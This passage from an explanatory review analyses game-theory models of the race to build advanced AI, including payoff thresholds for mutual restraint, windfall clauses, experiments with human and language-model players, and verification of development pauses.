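The leader does better by promising to give away most of the prize, because its rival then has less reason to rush and the leader can act safely. The loser also gets some satisfaction from the donations. Bova and colleagues found that companies gained most from joining when the competition was most dangerous, and would rarely want to leave once they learned how capable their rivals were. They propose making the clause binding only once every competitor has signed, so that no company risks giving away a prize that a rival would have kept.

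That condition is hard to meet if some competitors are in China. The winner must also be able to share the prize. A company can donate profits, but a government that used AI to gain a military advantage over its rivals could hardly give away 80% of that advantage. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company rich enough to trigger the clause might also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts that would enforce it.

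A company can also change its promise before the windfall arrives. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and everything above that was to go to the non-profit that controlled it. When it restructured in October 2025, it removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead, so the non-profit will still benefit if OpenAI makes a fortune.

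## The argument that dangerous capability is no loss to give up

Paying developers to hold back makes sense only if they are giving up something worth having, and some writers doubt that they are. A system that might kill its owner along with everyone else is worth its likely gains minus its likely harm. If the harm is larger, a developer loses nothing by not building the system, however much money it could have made. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early version of this argument in Time in 2023. She wrote that one side can win a classic arms race, but the AI itself may win an AI race, so rushing can be the losing move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she grants that the point is hard to get across, because the companies say they are racing and are clearly moving fast. Their hurry shows they think the prize is worth having, but they could be wrong.

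### When building alone stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, turns the argument into a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds, nothing happens and both get 0. If one builds, it loses control of its system with probability p, and the catastrophe costs each side D. Otherwise it wins, gains W and takes that amount from its rival. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters. The average payoffs are:

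| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 0 |
| Player builds alone (T) | (1 − p)W − pD |
| Both build (P) | −pD |
| Player holds back alone (S) | −(1 − p)W − pD |

Let p be the probability of catastrophe, W the value of winning and D the harm from catastrophe. Building alone beats a joint pause only if (1 − p)W exceeds pD, or equivalently if p is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a player that builds alone cannot lose.

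Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. With W at 1 and D at 9, the payoffs at two levels of risk are:

| Risk of catastrophe | R | T | S | P | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.8 | Stag hunt |

The earlier restraint game follows the same rule. A lone developer in that game had 35 to gain and only 20 to lose, so its threshold was 64%. For a player who thought disaster was as bad as losing 315, the threshold would be 10%.

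Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued earlier in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, and a country without one cannot retaliate. He concluded that mutual restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". The post's author replies that this threshold applies only to someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have both put the risk at 10% or more. If they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, neither should want to build while everyone else holds back.

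Above the threshold, each side's remaining reason to build is fear that the other will. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side also holds back is more than (1 − p)W/(pD). If D is nine times W, each side has to be 81% sure of the other when the risk of catastrophe is 12%, 44% sure when it is 20%, and 11% sure when it is 50%. Just above the threshold, an agreement is possible, but the two sides need to trust each other a great deal.

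### What belongs in W and D

Valuing a joint pause at zero does no harm if W and D measure the change from a world in which nobody builds, because W then includes the new medicines and wealth that a pause delays. In the post, however, W is only what the winner takes from the loser. Suppose AI also created benefits worth 1 to each side, whoever built it. A winner would then gain 2 instead of 1, and a loser would break even. With D still at 9, building alone would be worthwhile at risks below about 18%, up from 10%. Below 10%, both sides would rather race than pause together, which is a deadlock. The post allows for a deadlock at low risk if losing is less bad than winning is good, but only in a footnote.

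The zero also assumes that the pause prevents the catastrophe. If both sides stopped for five years and then built the same system with the same risk, they would only have postponed the loss. A pause is worth more if researchers use the time to lower p.

People in power may also weigh W and D very differently from the post's author. One reader replied that the winner might control the resources of much of the universe, which could make W as large as D or larger. The reader also said that a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see waiting as a death sentence. An elderly leader who thinks this way might accept a risk of 50%. D could also be small for a company that counts a disaster only as the end of its profits. These people can use the formula to work out what their values imply, but it cannot show that the values are wrong.

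### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and care most about survival. They describe three ways a state could destroy itself by racing.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. It might prefer to steal the model, but tighter security would make an attack more attractive. A state could also lose control of its own system. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress, and a sudden leap would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control. Even a system that stayed under control would give a handful of people as much power over their own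 country as over its enemies, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it beat China.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, anyone who believes in the temptation to race should also believe in the danger. The two do tend to grow together, which earlier seemed to make restraint harder. But this does not show that the danger outweighs the prize. Katzke and Futerman conclude that it does by assuming that states mainly want to survive, which gives victory little value except as protection. A government that wanted to dominate the world could accept everything they say about the risks and still race.

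For governments that do mainly want to survive, they describe the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It will build, because 10% is less than 20%. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the choice. They would not have to be perfect, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust would stop a state from cheating.

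### A pause that keeps the prize

In the model by Roussel and colleagues described earlier, the harm from losing control is weighed alongside the winner's advantage, the capability gap between the two states, and technological uncertainty, which determines how much luck decides the race. The harm is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk of racing on surveys of AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control.

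Depending on these variables, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds". In preemption, both race. In trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it. In harmony, both pause. The table applies their formulas to a case in which the loser gets nothing and luck plays a fairly small part. It shows how large the cost of losing control has to be for each world:

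| | Equal states | Leader wins 75% of the time if both pause | Leader wins 90% of the time if both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 2.9 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never |
| Subversion | Never | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.9 | Above 3.7 |

Preemption is hardest to eliminate when the states are close but not quite level, because the laggard can gain a lot by racing and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore it. A leader far ahead can pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard may exploit this. If the two states are equal and luck matters twice as much, racing gives less of an advantage, and trust becomes possible once losing control is about 0.8 times as bad as winning is good.

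At a 15% risk, the LessWrong formula requires catastrophe to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good before a state would keep a joint pause. For equal states in the model of Roussel and colleagues, it need be only 1.6 times as bad, because states that pause go on developing safely and each keeps an even chance of the prize. If a pause were worth nothing, the threshold would be 5.7 in their model too. States would accept restraint that delays the prize much more readily than restraint that gives it up for good, provided they believe that the delay would make it safe. That assumption is generous, since nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence, however slowly it is developed.

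In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the model, the same group accept that pausing may not yet be in states' interest. Current spending and rhetoric suggest to them that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they would lose. Their evidence that this is changing consists of polls, open letters and the founding of government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that any government is willing to give up capability.

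### Why states might race even when they fear the result

A joint pause can be stable without being the only stable outcome. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can each develop at a normal or an accelerated pace. If the shared harm from acceleration is larger than the expected gain from getting ahead, neither country wants to accelerate alone. But if both are already accelerating, neither wants to slow down alone, because it would fall behind and the danger would remain.

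The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates how two sides might end up there by imagining two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one candle is enough to burn it down. Neither would light one if the other did not. But if one is lighting candles anyway, the house is already at risk, so the other may as well light them too. He suggests that they got into the habit with tiny candles and kept it up when only large ones were on sale. AI developers may similarly be carrying the habit of pushing ahead, which was fairly safe when systems were weak, into a more dangerous period.

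The story depends on the second candle adding no risk. In Conitzer's model, a player that builds gains 1 but does expected damage, say 1.5, to each player. If the damage is the same whether one or both build, a player whose rival is building gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by abstaining, so it joins in. If the damage from two projects adds up, joining in adds 1.5 of damage for a gain of only 1, so a player does better to abstain whatever its rival does. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between. Racing is therefore easier to justify if all advanced systems would fail for the same reason than if each project adds its own risk.

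The economist David Tan gives the most pessimistic account. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) supposes that two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence and that the first to do so takes the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, D each player's loss in a disaster and π the chance that the system is safe. The leader gets πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower gets −(1 − π)D. The disaster term is the same for both, so it cancels out, and a player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

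Suppose that deploying costs 8, the system is 80% likely to be safe and a disaster would cost each player 100. Leading beats following if the prize is worth more than 10, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a player deploys even though it expects to lose by it. If a disaster would cost 500, the region runs from 10 to 135. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find something similar for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value.

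Tan's result is compatible with the LessWrong argument because the two compare different outcomes. With a prize of 20, the leader in the example expects −12 and the follower −20, so leading is better. If neither deployed, both would get 0. Tan leaves this outcome out because he assumes that the race has already begun and that each player expects the other to continue. His suicide region is a stag hunt in which neither player expects the other to hold back. He doubts that voluntary pauses would help, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. But an agreement in a stag hunt can work by changing what each side expects of the other. A player gains by deploying against a rival that holds back only when the prize is worth more than 35. In that case, an agreement would also have to change the payoffs.

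Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race. It might convince everyone that D is larger, but D has already cancelled out. This prediction is probably right for players who are sure their rival will go ahead. For players who could still agree to stop, a larger D makes the agreement more attractive, and in the LessWrong game it also reduces the trust they need.

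Fear of disaster can even make a player deploy sooner if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. In Tan's example, a player believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. It would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because it expects −28 from going first and −30 from letting the rival do so. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and thinks that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned this way. The incentive disappears if the rival would hold back too, so a developer that races for this reason should welcome a joint pause it can verify.

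Abraham and colleagues and the LessWrong post both assume that the two sides agree about the danger. Suppose instead that one side puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 5%, and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The optimist gains by building alone, so it builds whatever the other does. The pessimist would have kept a joint pause, but it now expects −1.8 if it builds and −2.6 if it does not, so it builds too.

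## How much danger it takes for mutual restraint to hold

Most of the games so far give each player a single decision, but an AI company can speed up again if a rival does. This changes how much danger it takes to keep companies from racing, because a company that breaks a pause may never benefit from its lead.

### Earlier models of the race

The early models left out the rival's response. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published the first version of the model that others later used to study the windfall clause. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses its level of safety once. If the maximum is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

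| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more rivals, more enmity and more knowledge. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while teams that know nothing about their rivals or themselves have less reason to cut it so far. But a team in this model can use what it knows only to decide how much to cut safety, and can't respond to what a rival does.

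*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that runs for many rounds. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Suppose the final prize is far larger than anything developers earn on the way. A population of safe developers then does better than a population of unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, because speed multiplies expected earnings by s and the risk of a setback multiplies them by 1 − p. However, developers copy whoever is doing better, as in LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, and an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Imitation therefore favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

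If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the danger is between them, everyone would do better if all developed safely, but the population drifts into unsafe development. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when the setback also hit the other developers. The developers in their model cannot negotiate or plan ahead, so the model may overstate how much danger companies would need to see before holding back.

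### Two companies that can watch each other

In the September 2026 paper that supplied the profit rates α and β used earlier, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that do plan ahead. At every moment, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.

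There is no risk of disaster while the capability of the more capable company, the leader, is at or below the level of safety. Once it exceeds that level, both companies face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The other company's capability does not affect the hazard. A pause does not remove the hazard at once, because the leader's existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up.

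A company with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). Development costs nothing, so a company that slows down saves no money and gives up only further capability and the profit that capability would have brought.

Two companies that start level with safety can race together at speed 1 or pace together at speed g. Their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no risk if they pace, and at α − β until disaster strikes if they race. Because the hazard may rise as they get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the changing one. It is an average of the hazards along the race, with more weight on the early ones because companies discount later profits and may not survive to earn them. A patient company discounts later profits less, so if the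 hazard rises over time, it faces a higher effective hazard than an impatient one.

Two cutoffs then determine what the companies can settle into:

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

The lower cutoff is the growth each company gives up when both pace. Each slows by 1 − g, and each unit of joint progress is worth α − β. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both would rather race, which is a deadlock. The upper cutoff is the growth a company gives up when it paces and its rival does not. Each unit of its own progress is worth α, and because the rival does not slow down, nothing offsets the loss.

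The gap between the cutoffs, (1 − g)β, is the competitive part of the sacrifice. It corresponds to the 15 that a lone developer took from its rival in the earlier two-player example, and a contribution game has nothing like it. If β were zero, the cutoffs would be equal, and a company would compare the danger only with its own lost growth.

### What the cutoffs mean in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh's example has α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, and its cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The rates are per unit of time, and the unit can be any length. If the companies discount their profits at 10% a year, the unit is 30 years. Full-speed development then adds 6.7% a year to a company's profit and takes 3.3% a year off its rival's. The cutoffs become hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year.

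Those hazards are higher than they may sound, since a 10% risk of disaster spread evenly over a decade is only about 1% a year. Two companies that believed in that 10% risk and cared only about profit would race in this example. The cutoffs also rise in proportion to the growth at stake. If full-speed development added 67% a year to a company's profit, with β rising in step, the cutoffs would be about 17% and 33% a year. (The model would then also require a discount rate above 33% a year, since otherwise the profits from racing would have no finite value.) As in the two-player example, a boom in AI makes restraint harder to sustain.

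The cutoffs match the classes of game used so far. Suppose that each company had to commit at the start to pacing or racing forever, and that the hazard were constant whenever either was ahead of safety. The four payoffs, as multiples of the companies' initial rate of profit, would be:

| Hazard | Both pace (R) | Race alone (T) | Pace alone (S) | Both race (P) | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
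| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.294 | 0.417 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.256 | 0.345 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.244 | 0.323 | Stag hunt |

The type of game changes at hazards of exactly 0.5 and 1.0. If the companies could never revise their choices, both would race at a hazard of 0.9, although each would rather both paced than both raced.

### Why the threat of a race can prevent one

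The companies can revise their choices, however, and Fudenberg and Koh show that this is enough to sustain pacing at any hazard above the lower cutoff. Each company threatens to race forever if the other ever speeds up, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The producers in the quota example made the same kind of threat. At a hazard of 0.9, a company that raced while its rival kept pacing would get 0.417, more than the 0.400 from pacing together. But the rival sees the change at once and races too, so the company gains nothing before its rival responds, unlike the cheat in the quota example. It ends up with only 0.345.

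The threat has to be credible, so a company whose rival has started to race must prefer racing to slowing down again. It does as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, a company with a lead might prefer to slow down rather than carry out the threat, but the threat is unnecessary there because no company gains by racing alone.

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can make mutual restraint hold. A company that races from a level start can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race, because the worst its rival can do is race as well. At a hazard of 0.4, that guarantee is 0.417, which is more than the 0.400 it would get from joint pacing.

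All of this assumes that each company sees the other's progress immediately, and pacing is harder to sustain if a company can hide a new AI model for a while. Even so, the model helps explain why Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength was dangerous. Such knowledge is harmful if a company can respond only by cutting corners before a single finish, but seeing a rival's moves is useful if the company can respond to each one.

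### Getting out of a race

Between the cutoffs, two companies that are already racing may continue even though both would be better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival, at an effective hazard of 0.9. If the leader slows to the speed of safety while the rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader has then been safe for a while but has lost its lead, and it resumes racing. It gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing throughout.

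If the rival instead joins in pacing when it catches up, the formula gives the leader 0.3699. By slowing down, the leader therefore loses about 0.005 if the rival doesn't join in and gains about 0.025 if it does. Slowing down is the better choice if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to join in. The leader needs little trust here, but the example is favourable because the hazard is close to the upper cutoff and the lead is small.

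A longer lead makes the offer less attractive to the leader. The rival's progress adds no danger until it draws level, so it has no reason to slow down before then, and a leader that paces gives up its entire lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the 30-year unit of time, the leader would rather race forever if its lead were worth more than about nine years of full-speed work. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is little more than one year. Roussel and colleagues found that a state far ahead could pause because it would probably still win. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so a larger lead only means that the leader loses more by pacing.

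Mutual restraint also requires that safety not be too far behind. If two equal companies are already ahead of it, they have to pause until it catches up, while still exposed to the danger of the systems they have. At a constant hazard of 0.9, they would wait up to about 3.7 years on the same scale. If safety needed longer, both would prefer to race on and accept the risk. On these assumptions, companies do better to agree to pace themselves before they get far ahead of safety.

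Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies that keep pace with safety then give up little. Paying into a fund for safety research could therefore reduce how much capability developers must forgo, but the model takes g as given, so it cannot show how much a fund would raise it. Faster research also doesn't rule out racing. If the hazard grows steadily with how far capability is ahead of safety, racing companies also run less far ahead when g is high, and Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can persist even when safety advances almost at full speed.

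Above the upper cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is ahead gains more from slowing down than it loses by giving up its lead, because slowing down lowers the risk at least until its rival catches up. Tan's players, by contrast, race however large the disaster would be, because each expects its rival to go ahead regardless. Two level companies in the table above face the same problem, since pacing against a racing rival is worse than racing at all three hazards. The cutoff therefore gives little reason to expect restraint if several developers are level and each is sure that the others will not stop.

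### When stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and examine a case in which a company that stops can never start again. In their model, only further development creates danger, so a company that has stopped can keep earning from what it has built.

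Competition then pushes the technology past the point where both companies would like to stop. If profits have the same exponential form as before, two companies that could bind themselves would stop when the hazard reached α − β, the growth they gain by advancing together, but in equilibrium they continue until it reaches α. With α = 2 and β = 1, they accept twice the hazard at which both would prefer to stop, even though each can see exactly what the other is doing. Neither stops earlier because the other would then continue alone, and a company that had stopped for good could not respond.

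In these two models, companies can thus sustain a reversible pause at lower levels of danger than a permanent one, even though opponents of a pause often point out that anyone could restart.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a company that suspects its rival of being unable or unwilling ever to stop. In the conditions they examine, two sensible companies would both prefer to stop immediately, but each would take some time to notice that the other had stopped. If trust is low, they are certain to race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. If trust is high, the chance that they race forever becomes very small. A company that is sure disaster is coming may therefore still race if it thinks its rival will never stop.

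### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online as rival companies in a race, and 340 people completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

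Unsafe moves also paid better immediately:

| Payoff in one round | Other player safe | Other player unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | R = 1 | S = 0.6 |
| Player unsafe | T = 2.4 | P = 2 |

The game is a deadlock because two unsafe players earn twice as much per round as two safe ones. At the end, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

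The setback changes the race as a whole. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, made up of half the prize and nine rounds at 1. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, which is less than 59 if the maximum risk is above about 13%. The average totals for players who stick to one kind of move are:

| Maximum risk | Both safe (R) | Unsafe against safe (T) | Safe against unsafe (S) | Both unsafe (P) |
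|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, the whole race is still a deadlock. At 60% and 90%, the table makes it look like a stag hunt because it leaves out a better way to defect. Against an always-safe opponent, a player needs only one unsafe move to finish half a step ahead and take the entire prize. In a nine-round race, that move raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 103 at a maximum risk of 60%, and to about 99 at 90%. Players are therefore still tempted to edge ahead when the maximum risk is very high, so the race remains a dilemma.

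Participants often chose unsafe development, and the level of risk made surprisingly little difference. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no effect in the comparison they had preregistered, between 60% and 90%. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task did not play more unsafely either.

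The opponent's last move mattered most. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This looks like a rough version of the threat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each side speeds up if the other does. But this threat sustains restraint only if players start out restrained, and many did not.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe move fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead, which fits the idea that people who are behind take more risks. This result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant without each player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han devised these analyses after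 their planned tests failed, and they acknowledge that the patterns do not establish causes.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models through the same two-player race in August 2026, using seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared the first five rounds with the human results:

| Player | Share of unsafe moves |
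|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Behaviour varied widely from person to person, while most models stayed within a narrow range.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two small OpenAI models. Adding rivals had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). But when the instructions described the company's boss as inclined to take risks, it made them more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). This may be because players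 that choose unsafe moves more often tend to end up in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same whatever its position.

Those instructions had a far larger effect than race position. Moving from the most cautious description of the boss to the most daring raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. How a language model plays may therefore depend more on how the game is described than on the payoffs.

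It is also unclear how well models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may do better, but their choices are poor evidence of what companies or governments would do.

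Neither experiment contains a shared catastrophe. The setback strikes only a player who wins or ties, and the loser keeps whatever it has earned. A player who fears the setback can therefore protect itself by finishing half a step behind. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that at a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy starts safe and then copies the opponent, partly because it leaves a more aggressive opponent to run the risk. Finishing behind would not protect a player if a rival's AI caused a disaster that killed everyone. Milinski's climate game had a shared loss but no rival to beat. An experiment closer to AI restraint would need players competing for a prize large enough to tempt them, and a disaster that ruins the winner and the loser alike.

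## Whether secret development can be detected and answered in time

In the laboratory races, players learned after every round what their opponents had done. Governments and companies that agreed to hold back AI would get no such report, and they would find it harder to prove they had kept their word than members of a common fund do. A member of a fund can point to a payment, even if others argue about what it is worth, but a government or company that has held back must convince the others that it has no forbidden project anywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, lists this burden of proving a negative among the challenges for AI agreements.

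An inspection can be useful even if it finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks it 80% likely that its rival is keeping to a pause, and that inspectors would have a 50% chance of finding a secret project if one existed. If they find nothing, that likelihood rises to about 89%. In the LessWrong game, with a 12% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, each side had to be 81% sure that the other was holding back before holding back was the better choice. One imperfect inspection would therefore raise the government's confidence above that threshold.

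Reassuring each side that the others are holding back works only in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if the others hold back, so inspections have to make a would-be cheat expect that the others will find out and respond before its lead becomes decisive.

### What inspectors learn besides the answer

Rivals could in principle inspect each other closely enough to catch any cheating, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because an inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

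In their model, this conflict matters more than the temptation to cheat. If monitoring exposed nothing but cheating, two states could always reach an agreement, however large the gain from a breakout and however slowly the other side could respond. A state caught cheating at once would end up where it would have been without an agreement, and both states would have saved the cost of arming until then. This is a good reply to the claim that advanced AI is too valuable for anyone to give up, but only if both sides prefer joint restraint to a race, which for AI requires a shared fear of disaster.

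Iraq shows how badly the conflict can end. It had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

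The Washington naval treaty did not need inspectors because spies and newspapers could follow the building of a battleship. Armies and aircraft were harder to watch. Britain refused inspections of them partly because France would have seen how weak British forces were and might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept such inspections at its own plants. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987, after American officials devised a narrower check: a sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others.

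Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst for things that are small, quick to make, similar to civilian products and kept close to other secrets. AI fits most of that description. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers, and an inspector who could tell them apart might also see the model's weights or the methods used to train it. A neutral third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each had complied. But both sides would have to trust it, and after Iraq a government might reasonably suspect that some of the inspectors were spies for its rival.

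### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies face a smaller version of this problem because they can use a new model internally before anyone outside knows about it. Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model of two companies that pace themselves at the speed of safety, g. In this version, a company's progress becomes visible only when it deploys the result, after a fixed lag, L. A company can break the agreement and work at full speed for that long while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out, it races too, but the company that cheated keeps a lead of L(1 − g). If g is half of full speed, a one-year lag produces a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

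Pacing can continue only if the lag is short enough that the cheat's gain from this lead does not exceed its loss from the race. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.9, the cheat's payoff rises from 0.345 towards 0.417 as the lag grows. Each company gets 0.400 if both keep pacing, and the cheat's payoff passes that level at a lag of 0.61 units of time. Beyond that lag, the threat of a race no longer deters cheating.

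The limit depends heavily on the danger. Suppose again that full-speed development adds 67% a year to a company's profit and takes 33% off its rival's, with g at one half, and that companies discount their profits at 40% a year. If the hazard is the same at any distance ahead of safety, the formula gives:

| Hazard a year when ahead of safety | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 17% | Pacing fails at any lag |
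| 18% | 4 months |
| 20% | 11 months |
| 25% | 2.6 years |
| 30% | 5.8 years |
| Above 33% | Pacing can survive any lag |

A delay of a few months would therefore break an agreement only when the danger is barely high enough to support one. Real agreements could probably tolerate less delay, because the model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. A real company could use the system to speed up its research and widen its lead, and the system might also cause a disaster inside the company.

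Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early. They could, for example, let an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the company. A company that does so gives up some secrecy, but its rivals have more reason to keep pacing their own development.

### How the time to respond runs out

Gan asks how long a pause between two countries could last if either might secretly resume development. In the scenario, one country is six months behind the other. It advances mostly by picking up the leader's methods and partly through its own research. It has less to pick up as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the secret work and restart its own.

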